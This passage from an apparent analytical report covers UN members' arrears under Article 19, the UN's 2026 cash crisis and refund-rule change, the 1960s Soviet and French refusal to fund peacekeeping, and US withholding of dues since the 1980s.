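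Comoros and Somalia have had similar problems. The Assembly exempted both, along with Sao Tome and Principe, in 2021. All three still had exemptions in January 2023, and the Committee recommended exempting them again in June 2024, so a measure meant to be temporary had become routine. But Comoros and Somalia were no longer on Guterres's list in February 2025. Since the list includes exempt members, both must have brought their debts below the threshold. In 2021 that would have taken $871,632 from Comoros and $1,443,640 from Somalia, so the UN can sometimes recover sums of this size from poor states even after repeated exemptions.

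The Assembly released a member from a large debt altogether only once in the period the Repertory covers. In 1995 it accepted South Africa's request not to pay its dues for 1974 to 1994, citing the exceptional circumstances of apartheid. Other members bore the cost by giving up credits, and the Assembly ruled out using the case as a precedent.

### Who lost the vote in 2026

Press accounts are a poor guide to this year's list. On 3 February 2026 Report named the nine states in Guterres's letter of February 2025, which the article cites: Afghanistan, Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Congo, Ecuador, Grenada, Guinea-Bissau, Sao Tome and Principe, and Venezuela. By September 2025 only Afghanistan, Bolivia, Sao Tome and Principe, and Venezuela were still on the list. The September list is also out of date, because the UN repeats the calculation every 1 January.

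On 15 January 2026 the Assembly took note of a new letter. *Tackle Injustice, Impunity Head On, Secretary-General Urges Delegates*, a UN summary of the meeting, gives the number of members over the threshold as nine but does not name them. The match with the number on the old list is a coincidence. If the four debtors from September were still among the nine, five others had passed the threshold at the new year. The UN schedule of Assembly meetings lists three follow-up letters, dated 3 February, 9 February and 13 March. The Secretary-General normally sends these when members have made their minimum payments, so the number had probably fallen by the spring.

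The position of the four longer-standing debtors is clearer.

| Member | Minimum payment, September 2025 | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | $448,288 | Exemption refused; almost certainly no vote |
| Bolivia | $762,957 | Exempt until the end of the session in September |
| Sao Tome and Principe | $785,653 | Exempt until the end of the session in September |
| Venezuela | $115,615,828 | No vote |

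Venezuela is the only firm case of a state without a vote. A UN official told reporters in late January that Venezuela had lost its voting rights and that the UN did not expect to receive its arrears, because of sanctions and the country's financial difficulties (The National, 2026). The official put the arrears at about $38 million, far below the minimum payment in Guterres's letter. The official's figure covers only the regular budget. The letter's figure covers all the dues that count under Article 19, so it is the better guide to what Venezuela would have to pay to vote.

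In April 2017 Venezuela needed to pay $5,113,575 to recover its vote, according to UN Tribune's *Venezuela, Libya, Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Non-Payment of Dues*, and by August it had paid. By January 2023 it needed to pay $76,244,991, as Editorji reported from that year's letter. The longer a debtor waits, the more it must pay at once for a vote that is worth no more to it than before, so at some point the penalty probably stops having any effect.

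The next Article 19 test is on 1 January 2027. The United States should pass it after its September payments, which also included $102 million for peacekeeping, according to RYT9. Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe need either new exemptions or enough money to bring their arrears below the Article 19 threshold.

### Iran and other debtors under sanctions

Iran lost its vote in January 2021, when it needed to pay $16,251,298. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Seven UN Members Lose Right to Vote over Unpaid Dues* reported that Niger, Libya, the Central African Republic, Congo, South Sudan and Zimbabwe lost theirs at the same time. Later in the same session, only Iran and the Central African Republic were still without a vote, according to the newspaper's *Iran, Central African Republic Lose Voting Rights in UN General Assembly*.

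Iran had money, but its government said that American sanctions prevented the transfer because banks feared punishment for handling Iranian funds. Iran recovered its vote in June 2021, after the United States, which itself owed the UN far more, allowed it to pay from Iranian money frozen in South Korea. Iran fell behind and lost its vote again in January 2022. South Korea's government then announced that it had paid about $18 million on Iran's behalf from the same frozen funds.

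This looks like a condition beyond a member's control, but Iran was not among the states that the Assembly exempted in 2021. An earlier case suggests that a request for an exemption might have failed. In 1995 Iraq argued that the Security Council's embargo had cut it off from its financial resources. It offered to pay in its own currency or from $300,000 of frozen funds. The UN rejected the first offer because its agencies in Iraq did not need the currency, and the second because the Council had allowed the release of frozen money only for humanitarian purposes. The Committee on Contributions could not agree on the request. Some members thought the statistics inadequate, and one view was that the matter was political and outside the Committee's mandate. The Fifth Committee then voted 48 to 3, with 23 abstentions, to close the debate on Iraq's proposal, and Iraq remained on the list.

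A reasonable argument for this strictness is that a government can often end Security Council sanctions by changing its conduct. The argument is weaker for sanctions that one state imposes alone, because that state could in practice remove another member's vote by blocking its payment. The Assembly could then restore the vote only by granting an exemption.

### Is the penalty rarely enforced?

The UN does enforce Article 19 against small debtors, despite the article's reputation as a threat that is seldom carried out. The Secretary-General's letters of 24 January 2019, 17 January 2023 and 13 January 2025 listed eight, nine and ten members over the arrears threshold. Some of these had exemptions, but six members lost their votes in January 2023 and seven in January 2021. The numbers used to be higher. In April 2017, 18 members were over the threshold and 13 could not vote. An undated bulletin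 by the advocacy group UN Watch, *Forty-five countries lose their right to vote at the General Assembly*, counted 45 states without a vote and seven more with exemptions.

Many of these debts are tiny. Niger needed to pay $6,733 in 2021 and Congo $11,454 in February 2025. Poverty alone is unlikely to explain why a government fails to pay so little, so poor administration is probably part of the reason. Governments also tend to settle such debts quickly. The number of members over the threshold fell from ten in January 2025 to four by the time of the Secretary-General's letter of 9 June 2025. The penalty may work best as a reminder that embarrasses a foreign ministry into paying an overlooked bill, though some of these governments might have paid by June anyway.

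Some members with larger debts have received more help. In the mid-1990s Belarus and Ukraine were close to losing their votes over peacekeeping dues. They argued that their rates dated from the 1970s, when both belonged to the Soviet Union, and no longer matched their means. The Assembly agreed to treat these arrears as beyond their control. It then moved both states to a group with lower rates, after Portugal and Greece volunteered to pay more. Belarus and Ukraine had a good case, but few small debtors can expect the Assembly to change other members' dues to help them.

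No permanent member of the Security Council has ever lost its Assembly vote under Article 19. The Soviet Union and France kept theirs because other members would not enforce the rule. The United States has kept its vote by paying enough to stay below the threshold, as it did in 1999 and 2026. In January 2026 it owed nearly $2.2 billion in overdue and current regular dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but it could still vote, while Venezuela could not. Because the threshold depends on each member's own dues, the largest payer can owe far more than any other member before losing its vote. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor, has an almost identical rule, and 46 of its members were over the threshold in May 2026, according to its *Letter dated 15 May 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026).

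## What the UN's accounts show about late and missing payments

The UN applies the Article 19 test to members' debts once a year, on 1 January, but it has to pay salaries and rent all year. Its managers therefore track payments every month and brief the Fifth Committee on them each May and October. On 7 May 2026, Catherine Pollard, the head of management, gave the Committee the totals for the end of April (United Nations, 2026).

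The latest figures are for 30 September. India's delegate gave the totals to the Committee on 19 October, according to The Tribune's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service has published the American share. The table is in millions of dollars, and most figures are rounded.

| Unpaid in 2026 | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Tribunals | Total |
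|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members, 30 April | 2,798 | 3,544 | 91 | 6,433 |
| United States, 30 April | 2,040 | 2,250 | 44 | 4,334 |
| China, 30 April | 429 | 870 | 9 | 1,308 |
| All members, 30 September | 1,460 | 4,100 | 87 | 5,647 |
| United States, 30 September | 1,310 | 2,950 | – | 4,260 |

In April the United States owed 67 per cent of the total, and the United States and China together owed 88 per cent. The other 191 members owed about $790 million between them.

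By the end of September the total had fallen by almost $800 million, but the American share had risen to about three quarters, even though the United States had just paid $827 million. Most of that money went to the regular budget. The United States paid only $102 million for peacekeeping in September, and its peacekeeping debt grew by $700 million between the two dates as new bills arrived.

### China pays late and the United States leaves bills unpaid

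The UN's accounts distinguish late payers from non-payers better on 31 December than in April, when a state that will pay in September looks the same as one that will not pay at all. Members ended 2025 owing the regular budget a record $1.57 billion. The United States owed $1.5 billion of this, or 181 per cent of its dues for a year, according to *UN liquidity crisis* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). China owed the regular budget nothing, because it had finished paying on 29 October.

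China finished paying its 2024 bill on 27 December, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). In 2026 it finished on 1 September. In May, ISHR listed China among the states whose punctuality had worsened most since 2019, but China's last two payments have each come about two months earlier than the one before. The 2026 payment was still almost seven months late. China's bill that year was $641.4 million, about a fifth of the total the UN charged for the regular budget.

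These dates can hide earlier part payments, because the UN's public list gives only the day on which a state finishes paying. China owed the regular budget only $429 million at the end of April, so it had apparently paid about a third of its $641.4 million bill by then, although Business Standard reported that it paid the whole amount in September. Human Rights Watch says the UN lacked nearly half its regular budget money for all of 2024 and ten months of 2025 because of American and Chinese delays. If China also paid in instalments in those years, the gap was smaller.

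China's peacekeeping debt rises and falls. It was $870 million in April, but around the beginning of July a UN official put it at $65 million, according to Dunyo's *UN Warns of Possible Funding Shortfall in September* (2026). At the end of September, two members owed about 88 per cent of the $4.1 billion outstanding. Subtracting the American debt leaves roughly $660 million for the second member, which India's delegate did not name but which was almost certainly China. China must have paid most of its old bills by the summer and then fallen behind on new ones.

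Late payment still does harm because managers hold back spending until the money arrives. When China finished paying for 2024, the UN had four days left to use that year's budget. By then it could not hire staff or run programmes for the earlier months.

### Most states pay in the end

Fifty-five members paid their 2026 regular dues on time. Their bills totalled about $941 million according to the United Nations list, or 29 per cent of the year's total. The number of members that had paid in full rose from 106 at the end of April to 143 by 1 October.

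By the end of 2025, 151 members had paid their contributions for the year in full, compared with 117 in 2002, yet the UN had record arrears. The number of states that have paid is a poor measure of how much money is missing because it counts Tuvalu and the United States equally. Forty-two states had not paid in full, and the United States owed about 95 per cent of the unpaid amount, or $1.5 billion. The other 41 owed roughly $80 million, including $38 million owed by Venezuela and $20 million by Mexico.

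ISHR sorted members by their payment habits since 2019. Twenty always paid within 30 days, including Armenia, India, Switzerland and Ukraine. Another 52 often had unpaid dues at the end of the year, and nine always did: Afghanistan, Argentina, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Sao Tome and Principe, South Sudan, Suriname, Syria and the United States. Poverty and war probably explain some of these cases, but Ukraine, which is at war, paid its 2026 bill on 9 January. Two of the nine, Pakistan and Argentina, nonetheless paid in full in June 2026.

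Far fewer states are up to date on peacekeeping. Only 52 had paid everything they owed at the end of 2025. By late May 2026 the number was 57, compared with 109 for the regular budget and 91 for the tribunals, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026). This is probably partly because the UN bills members separately for each mission during the year, and one small unpaid bill keeps a state from counting as fully paid. The low number therefore makes serious debtors seem more common than they are. After the United States and China, the largest peacekeeping debtor in April was Venezuela, which owed $94 million.

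### Refunds of money that never arrived

Until June 2026 the UN had to credit unspent budget money to its members even if it had never received that money. Ellmers (2026) illustrates the rule in *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026* with a hypothetical year in which the UN has a budget of $1 billion, collects $800 million and spends $900 million. The UN has spent $100 million more than it received, presumably by drawing on reserves, but under the old rule it still owes its members $100 million because it spent that much less than its budget.

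Suppose one member with a 20 per cent share paid nothing and all the others paid in full. The paying members would get $80 million of the refund off their next bills. The defaulter's share, $20 million, would still reduce its debt from $200 million to $180 million.

Now suppose the budget stays at $1 billion, the same member keeps refusing to pay, and the reserves are empty. The others owe $800 million less their credit, and the UN can spend only what they pay. Each refund makes the next one larger (figures in millions of dollars):

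| Year | Collected | Spent | Credit to paying members for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 900 | 80 |
| 2 | 720 | 720 | 224 |
| 3 | 576 | 576 | 339 |
| 4 | 461 | 461 | 431 |

By the fourth year the UN would be running on less than half its approved budget, though only a fifth of its dues went unpaid each year. The actual decline has been much slower, because real defaulters usually pay something and the Assembly can lower the budget. Even so, in early 2026 the UN returned $227 million of regular budget money that it had never collected and set a further $72 million against members' arrears, according to a letter from Guterres that Ellmers cites.

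Much larger refunds were due to follow. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports estimates by Ramanathan, the Controller. Without a change, the UN would have had to return about $225 million for peacekeeping in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and $900 million for peacekeeping in July 2027. He told delegates that the UN could not have returned the total of $1.5 billion and kept operating. The $1.3 billion in Pollard's May warning covered only the two refunds due in 2027.

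The trial rule of 30 June 2026 limits refunds to money the UN has received. In the first year of the example, the UN would return nothing under this rule because it spent more than it collected, and the defaulter would still owe the full $200 million. If the UN had collected $800 million and spent $750 million, it would return $50 million instead of $250 million. Ramanathan expected the UN to return about $320 million over the next twelve months, which would leave it with $1.2 billion more than under the old rule.

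Press reports give different start dates for the change. Xinhua says July 2027, while Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) says it took effect on 1 July 2026. Ramanathan's figures fit the earlier date better. If the change began in July 2027, the UN would still have to make the first two refunds, which total $645 million, about twice what he expected it to return.

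The new rule does not make any debtor pay. The day after the vote, Ramanathan said the regular budget had no cash beyond August. The trial also ends after four years, when members could let the old rule return. States that pay in full lose the reductions they received under the old rule when others defaulted, which came at the expense of the UN's work. The United Kingdom supported the idea of a change but had warned in May that a badly designed one could have unintended effects on how promptly members pay.

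### What managers cut

The UN can shrink because the Assembly approves a smaller budget, which also reduces members' dues, or because managers lack the cash to spend what the Assembly has approved. The two have happened together since 2025, and descriptions of the crisis often confuse them.

The approved regular budget fell by about 7 per cent, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) calls this a 15 per cent reduction, which does not match the totals. It puts the cut in staffing at 19 per cent. Guterres's first proposal for 2026 would have funded 13,809 posts, and his revised proposal cut that to 11,594 (Global Issues, 2025).

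The UN has lost fewer staff than posts. Guterres said in October 2026 that the Secretariat had absorbed the loss of 3,116 regular budget posts, but that reassignments and a voluntary departure scheme had reduced the effect on staff (Global Issues, 2026). In September the Congressional Research Service reported that the UN was completing just over 1,000 staff departures. Cutting a vacant post doesn't put anyone out of work, and a long hiring freeze leaves many posts vacant.

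The hiring freeze has slowed investigations that governments ordered. The UN Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in February 2025, but the inquiry hired its first team members sixteen months later, in June 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that many other inquiries have only 40 to 60 per cent of their budgeted staff. The UN human rights office also cut its missions from 11,000 in 2024 to 5,000 in 2025. Unpaid assessments explain only part of that fall, because the office also lost voluntary funding.

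Peacekeeping managers began cutting spending by 15 per cent in the 2025–26 budget year because of announced reductions in members' payments. Missions have lost staff and run fewer patrols. The Assembly then approved a smaller budget for 2026–27.

Some of the cost of late payments fell on states that had contributed troops. These states often also supply vehicles and other equipment, and the UN reimburses them for its use. In May 2026 the equipment payments were nine months behind, and the UN owed about $483 million. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, said the delays in effect forced contributing states to finance the missions. Payments for troops were up to date, so managers had apparently given priority to paying for troops over equipment. By October, according to The Tribune, the UN had settled the equipment claims for active missions and still owed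 about $30 million for closed ones.

UN officials gave progressively later dates in 2026 for when the regular budget would run out of cash. In January Guterres expected the money to last until July. In May Pollard said mid-August, and at the beginning of July Ramanathan said the end of August. China then finished paying on 1 September, and the United States paid $725 million later that month. Each warning was a forecast based on expected payments, and managers were restricting spending all year to make the cash last longer, so the later dates and payments do not show that the warnings were exaggerated. Payments can also arrive too late to prevent such cuts. A year earlier, at the end of September 2025, the regular budget had $305 million in cash, including money borrowed from reserves (United Nations (2025)). That would have covered about a month of the approved budget.

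### Limits of the figures

Totals for unpaid dues depend heavily on the date. Members owed the regular budget $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. When the UN issued $3.25 billion in new bills in January, the total must have risen to more than $4 billion, although no member had yet missed a deadline for 2026. It then fell to $2.8 billion in April and $1.46 billion in September. The April total was higher than December's even though Pollard reported that more states had paid in full by the end of April than at the same point in any of the previous 20 years. Comparing the same date in different years is therefore safer. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the regular budget debt fell from $1.87 billion to $1.46 billion, while the peacekeeping debt rose from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

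In May the European Union's delegate said unpaid assessments had reached nearly 76 per cent of total assessments. The unpaid amount includes debt from earlier years, but the total covers only the latest period's bills, so the percentage does not show how much of those bills remained unpaid. By the end of April members had paid just over half of their 2026 regular dues and more than 70 per cent of the peacekeeping bills issued since July 2025.

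A debt can also fall without any payment, as it did when the UN applied $72 million in credits to arrears in early 2026. A state with a small balance may have paid promptly all year or cleared a large debt the day before the balance was recorded.

The accounts don't show why a government pays late or not at all. In his letter of 28 January, Guterres wrote that the present crisis was "categorically different" from earlier ones because governments had formally announced decisions not to pay (Dawn, 2026). His evidence was those announcements, since a delay could have left the same unpaid balance. China's delegate told the Fifth Committee in May that his country had a record of paying in full. Its late payments could reflect slow administration, a wish to hold on to the cash or political pressure, and the payment dates are consistent with all three. The American peacekeeping debt combines withholding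 under the 25 per cent cap, other withholding and late payment, but neither the Congressional Research Service paper nor the UN's published totals show how much of the $2.95 billion is due to each.

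## The Soviet and French refusal to pay, 1960–1965

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, refused to pay for peacekeeping. They argued that the General Assembly had no right to bill them for it, and that they therefore had no debt to which Article 19 could apply.

The dispute concerned two forces. After Israel attacked Egypt in late October 1956, Britain and France vetoed action by the Security Council and then joined the attack. In November the Assembly set up the UN Emergency Force to supervise a ceasefire in Sinai. In July 1960 the Council authorised a much larger operation in the Congo, which had just become independent of Belgium. The Assembly divided the costs of both among all members. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) lists the charges, including an initial $10 million for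 the Sinai force, $48.5 million for the Congo operation up to the end of 1960 and another $100 million for the next ten months. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, while France paid for the Sinai force but not for the Congo operation.

### The case against paying

The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could decide to use a force. The Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to it any question on which "action is necessary". Article 43 provides for agreements between the Council and members on the troops and facilities that each will supply, and the Soviet Union held that these agreements would settle who paid for the force. It concluded that the costs were not "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17, which it read as covering only the UN's ordinary running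 costs.

France raised a related objection. On matters of peace and security, the Assembly can recommend that a state act but cannot order it to. France argued that if a state is free to ignore a recommendation, the Assembly cannot make it pay for carrying the recommendation out. Otherwise, the Assembly could use its power to approve the budget to turn recommendations into commands.

The Congo operation was harder to attack in this way because the Council itself had authorised it. Critics argued instead that the Secretary-General had chosen which states would send troops, when that choice belonged to the Council. This was one of their weaker arguments, because on 22 July 1960, after he had reported which states he had asked, the Council unanimously commended his work, with the Soviet Union and France both present.

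Political grievances lay behind the legal ones. The Soviet government thought the Congo operation had helped Western interests and undermined the country's first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. According to a Fifth Committee record, one delegate complained that the operation's instigators wanted every member to share the cost of their "aggressive acts", and warned that paying would set a precedent for bypassing the Security Council.

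If the legal argument for refusing to pay were correct, the Article 19 penalty could not apply, whatever the motive for the refusal. The Assembly can apportion only expenses of the Organization, so a member that ignored any other charge would have no arrears from it, however many years passed. Any state could use the same argument against any budget item it considered unlawful. The United States took the opposite view in its written statement to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the Assembly's decisions to assess members had in themselves created binding obligations.

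### The advisory opinion

In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether the spending it had authorised for the two forces were "expenses of the Organization". France proposed asking the Court to decide first whether the Assembly had authorised the spending in conformity with the Charter, but the Assembly rejected the amendment. The Court replied that this vote did not stop it from considering the point if it wished to. It also held that the question was not too political to answer, reasoning that almost any interpretation of the Charter has political consequences.

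The Court began with the wording of Article 17, whose first paragraph gives the Assembly power over "the budget" while its third refers to the "administrative budgets" of the specialised agencies. The drafters evidently knew the difference, so the Court saw no reason to read the word "administrative" into the first paragraph. The Assembly's practice supported this reading. Every year since 1947 it had provided for unforeseen costs of maintaining peace and security, usually without a vote against, and the 1962 budget included $6.4 million for technical programmes that went well beyond administrative costs.

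The Court then pointed out that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive. Only the Council can order coercion against a state, and the Court held that this is the "action" that Article 11 reserves for it. The Assembly can still organise a peacekeeping force if the states concerned agree. The Sinai force entered Egypt with the government's consent and had no mandate to compel anyone to withdraw. The troops in the Congo had no authority to take military action against any state either.

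The Court found that Article 43 did not support the objectors' case, because neither force was an enforcement action. Even in an enforcement action, a state negotiating an agreement with the Council could insist that the UN bear part of the cost, and the Assembly would then have to apportion that part. The judges added that the Council was not powerless in an emergency merely because states had not yet concluded such agreements.

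The Court adopted a broad test for what counts as an expense. Spending must serve a purpose of the United Nations, and when the organisation claims with good reason to be pursuing one, it is presumed to have acted within its powers. The purposes in Article 1 of the Charter include peace, friendly relations, economic and social cooperation and human rights, so very little spending would fail the test.

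Most contentiously, the Court said that if the Assembly had done something only the Council could do, this would be an internal irregularity and would not necessarily free members from paying for it. Similarly, an agent who exceeds his powers can still bind a company to outsiders. The Court also noted that the UN has no procedure for testing whether a resolution is valid, so each organ must judge its own powers, at least initially.

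Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge who voted with the majority, doubted this comparison. In his separate opinion, published by the International Court of Justice (1962), he pointed out that a dispute between the UN and its members over their duty to pay is internal, with no outsiders to protect. If the Charter gives a function exclusively to one organ, it must be because that organ's composition matters. His objection is strong because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council but only one vote among many in the Assembly, so the choice of organ decided whether it could be made to pay for a force against its will. However, Fitzmaurice did not think he had to settle the point.

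The Court concluded by nine votes to five that the spending on both forces counted as expenses of the Organization. The dissenters included its Polish president, Bohdan Winiarski, who argued that the UN's broad purposes did not entitle it to use any means it liked. He thought the Charter's drafters had chosen to give up some useful action rather than upset the balance between the organs. Vladimir Koretsky, the Soviet judge, accused the majority of letting the ends justify the means, and held that peacekeeping and its financing belonged to the Security Council. The Greek judge Jean Spiropoulos, who voted with the majority, refused to say whether the operations complied with the Charter. He thought the rejection of the French amendment showed that the Assembly did not want an answer.

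The opinion also left the duty to pay partly unsettled. The Court said that the Assembly had asked only what counts as an expense, which it treated as separate from how the Assembly divides expenses and what members must then pay. Elsewhere in *Certain Expenses*, the Court did state that apportionment creates an obligation to pay. The article *Expenses of the United Nations for Peace-Keeping Operations* concluded that the opinion in effect bound members to pay for both forces, though the Court avoided saying so outright.

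In December 1962 the Assembly accepted the advisory opinion by 76 votes to 17, with eight abstentions. The vote did not bring in the money, because the opinion was not binding and the Soviet Union and France rejected its reasoning. They disputed the Assembly's powers, so another Assembly resolution was unlikely to change their position. According to the UN's record of a later Fifth Committee meeting, one delegate put the organization's unpaid obligations at almost double that year's budget.

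### A session without votes

When the nineteenth session opened on 1 December 1964, the Soviet Union and several of its allies were over the Article 19 threshold. France passed it on 1 January 1965. The United States held that they had already lost their votes, while the Soviet Union maintained that they owed nothing. The first vote would force the Assembly to decide whether to count the votes of these states, and delegates feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN if its vote was not counted.

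Members therefore agreed to do only what could be done without voting. They heard speeches until 27 January. The president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, consulted delegations privately and announced a decision if nobody objected. On 10 February the Assembly used this procedure for appointments and several reports, including one on Palestinian refugees. The Secretary-General, U Thant, had proposed that it settle the few remaining items the same way, including interim permission to spend money in 1965, and then go into recess.

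Albania, a small communist state that had broken with the Soviet Union and sided with China, tried to end the arrangement. On 16 February its delegate proposed that the Assembly start its normal work at once and asked for a roll-call vote. Two days later, according to the United Nations' *1330th Plenary Meeting* (1965), Quaison-Sackey ruled that there was a consensus against reopening the decision not to vote. The Albanian delegate challenged the ruling. Under the Assembly's rules a challenge must go to an immediate vote, so the Assembly had to vote on the ruling to preserve the arrangement.

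The US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, let the vote go ahead, saying it concerned only procedure and could not affect whether Article 19 applied. Members then rejected Albania's challenge by 97 votes to two, with 13 abstentions. Only Mauritania supported Albania. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted with the majority, and France abstained.

Stevenson's distinction allowed the session to end, but it has no basis in Article 19, which removes a debtor's vote in the Assembly and makes no exception for procedural votes. The Albanian delegate immediately pointed out that states the United States had wanted to bar from voting had just voted. Mauritania's delegate blamed both sides, accusing the Soviet Union of shifting power from the Assembly to the Security Council and the United States of claiming a monopoly on interpreting the Charter. He also asked members to denounce threats to withdraw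 from the UN.

### The settlement and Goldberg's reservation

Before adjourning, the Assembly created a 33-member Special Committee on Peace-keeping Operations to seek a solution. The committee struggled even to describe the problem. According to a United Nations record, one delegate suggested wording in June 1965 that would mention Article 19 without prejudging any member's position.

The United States made the decisive move. Stevenson had died in July, and on 16 August his successor, Arthur Goldberg, told the committee that the United States still believed Article 19 applied, but recognised that the Assembly was not prepared to enforce it and would no longer stand in the way of normal work. But he added that if some members could refuse to share the cost of certain UN activities, the United States reserved the same option where it had compelling reasons. A correction to the United Nations'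 *Summary Record of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1965) shows that his delegation later asked for "compelling" to be changed to "strong and compelling".

The extra words made the reservation sound more restrained, though the United States would still judge its own reasons. Goldberg still held, contrary to the Soviet reading of the Charter, that members had to pay what the Assembly apportioned. He claimed an exception only because others had in practice been given one. The reservation was therefore a political claim to equal treatment, and its legal basis was weak. The Charter has no provision releasing one member from payment because another has defaulted, and the Assembly never endorsed the idea in a resolution.

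Within days, according to a UN record, Nigeria's delegate expressed regret that the United States had thought it necessary to reserve the right to make exceptions to collective responsibility. He hoped that clearer rules would make such reservations unnecessary. He also noted that countries like his own, which had paid all their peacekeeping dues, were now expected to contribute again.

On 31 August the committee agreed on three points, set out in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1965). The Assembly would return to its normal rules. Nobody would raise Article 19 over the Sinai and Congo forces. Voluntary contributions would resolve the UN's financial difficulties, with highly developed countries giving substantial sums.

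France welcomed the deal but promised no money. The Dutch delegate, whose government had paid its dues in full, said any appeal should go first to rich countries in arrears. The Assembly adopted the committee's report the next day without a vote, and U Thant appealed urgently for contributions. In effect, the UN was now asking for donations to cover a debt that the Court had treated as compulsory. The settlement did not cancel any dues or change the wording of Article 19. It also covered only two operations, so members could still apply the penalty to other debts.

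### What defeated the penalty

In the United Nations' *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965), Albania's delegate said that the United States had been bluffing and that the vote of 18 February had exposed it. The outcome partly supports him. The Soviet Union kept its vote without paying for the two forces, and the United States, which had pressed hardest for the penalty, gave up. But the Soviet Union never had to defy the Article 19 penalty, because the Assembly didn't impose it. Most members disliked the likely consequences more than they disliked the debt. It was therefore never tested whether losing its vote would have made the Soviet Union pay.

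Many delegates said that the compromise had rescued the UN. U Thant told the closing meeting that a session which began in crisis was ending on a hopeful note. According to a later UN committee record, the following session was one of the most productive in the organisation's history, but the committee had neglected its main task, a full review of peacekeeping. The compromise clearly got the Assembly working again. Whether it saved the UN depends on what the Soviet Union would have done if it had lost its vote, and a threat to leave is poor evidence of that. The compromise also had serious drawbacks, since states that had paid saw others excused and the largest contributor claimed a right to choose its own exceptions.

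Contemporary lawyers tended to see the quarrel as one about power. Bell wrote in *A Legal Analysis of Article 19 of the United Nations Charter* that the reading of the article would affect where the UN made its decisions and whether it could act against the opposition of a great power. This account explains the refusal best, because paying would have conceded that the Assembly could commit the Soviet Union to military operations it could not veto, and one Assembly vote was worth little by comparison. It also explains why the Court's opinion changed so little, because the two governments disputed the authority of the Assembly, which had requested the opinion and accepted it.

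A harsher penalty might have worked, since a government may pay under protest if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. But other members would have been even less willing to impose one, such as suspension from the UN, on a nuclear power, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed suspension under the Charter. The Soviet vote to commend the Secretary-General's work in the Congo suggests that the legal argument for refusing to pay was not always sincere.

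The 1964 episode disproves the idea that Article 19 always takes effect automatically. It does not show that great powers always escape the rule, because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, but several allies also shared its position, five of the Court's fourteen judges had dissented, and other members feared a walkout. France's conduct helps a little to separate these causes. It was a permanent member throughout, yet it paid for one force and refused to pay for the other, so its status alone cannot explain the refusal. The United States, which had opposed the Soviet and French refusal, later raised a similar objection itself. It reduced its own dues over UN support for the Palestine Liberation Organization, on the ground that such spending was beyond the UN's powers, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*.

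## United States withholding, from the 1980s to 2026

The United States told the International Court of Justice in 1962 that members must pay what the General Assembly apportions, and Congress then called on the UN to secure prompt payment from all members. By the 1980s, Congress was withholding US dues. Chen (2024), in *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations*, traces the change to a distrust of the UN that had grown in the United States during the 1970s. Since then, the country has underpaid in four ways: it pays late, refuses to fund particular activities, makes payment conditional on reform, and caps its share of peacekeeping costs by law.

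### Paying a year late

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October. Until 1980 the government paid its UN dues for each calendar year from the fiscal year that had started the previous October, so it had the money before the bill came and regularly paid early. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1983 it moved each payment into the following fiscal year, and it has kept that schedule since. Even a prompt American payment is therefore about eight months late. Dues for 2024, for example, were payable early that year, but the money for them came from the fiscal year that began in October 2024.

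The delay saved the government money only once, during the changeover, when it avoided budgeting for roughly a year's dues. Returning to the old schedule would cost about as much, because one year's budget would have to cover two years' bills. At 2026 rates, the extra bill would be about $759 million for the UN's regular budget alone. This probably helps explain why the practice has lasted more than forty years.

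### Refusing to fund particular activities

Under a 1983 law, the United States withholds part of its share of regular budget programmes that benefit the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Congress and successive administrations have added other items. Reuters' *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* put these "policy-based withholdings" at about $153.4 million in August 2026, including $10.6 million meant for the UN Human Rights Council and money for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

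Such deductions do not necessarily reduce spending on the disputed programme. The UN sends each member a single bill for the whole regular budget, so an unpaid part leaves the general account short, and managers can keep funding the programme and cut something else. The sums are also small. Even if the whole $153.4 million belonged to the regular budget, it would be less than an eighth of what the United States still owed that budget after its September payment.

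Two later laws go much further. A 1990 law bars American funding for the UN or any specialised agency that gives the PLO the same standing as a member state. A 1994 law bars funding for any UN body that admits as a full member a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. These laws have influenced UN decisions. When the Assembly gave Palestine extra rights of participation in May 2024, its resolution confirmed that Palestine was still an observer without a vote, and Chen thinks this helped to avoid a cutoff of American funding.

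Other governments have taken up the idea of choosing what to fund. Over the past decade, many delegations have "disassociated" themselves from parts of the regular budget after failing to remove them in negotiations. In the 2024 budget, those parts included several investigations ordered by the Human Rights Council.

### Making payment depend on reform

Congress first used a large part of the dues as a bargaining tool in August 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment required the government to cut its contribution to 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget unless the UN gave its main financial contributors more say over the budget. The UN was then billing the United States for 25 per cent, so the cut would amount to a fifth of its dues.

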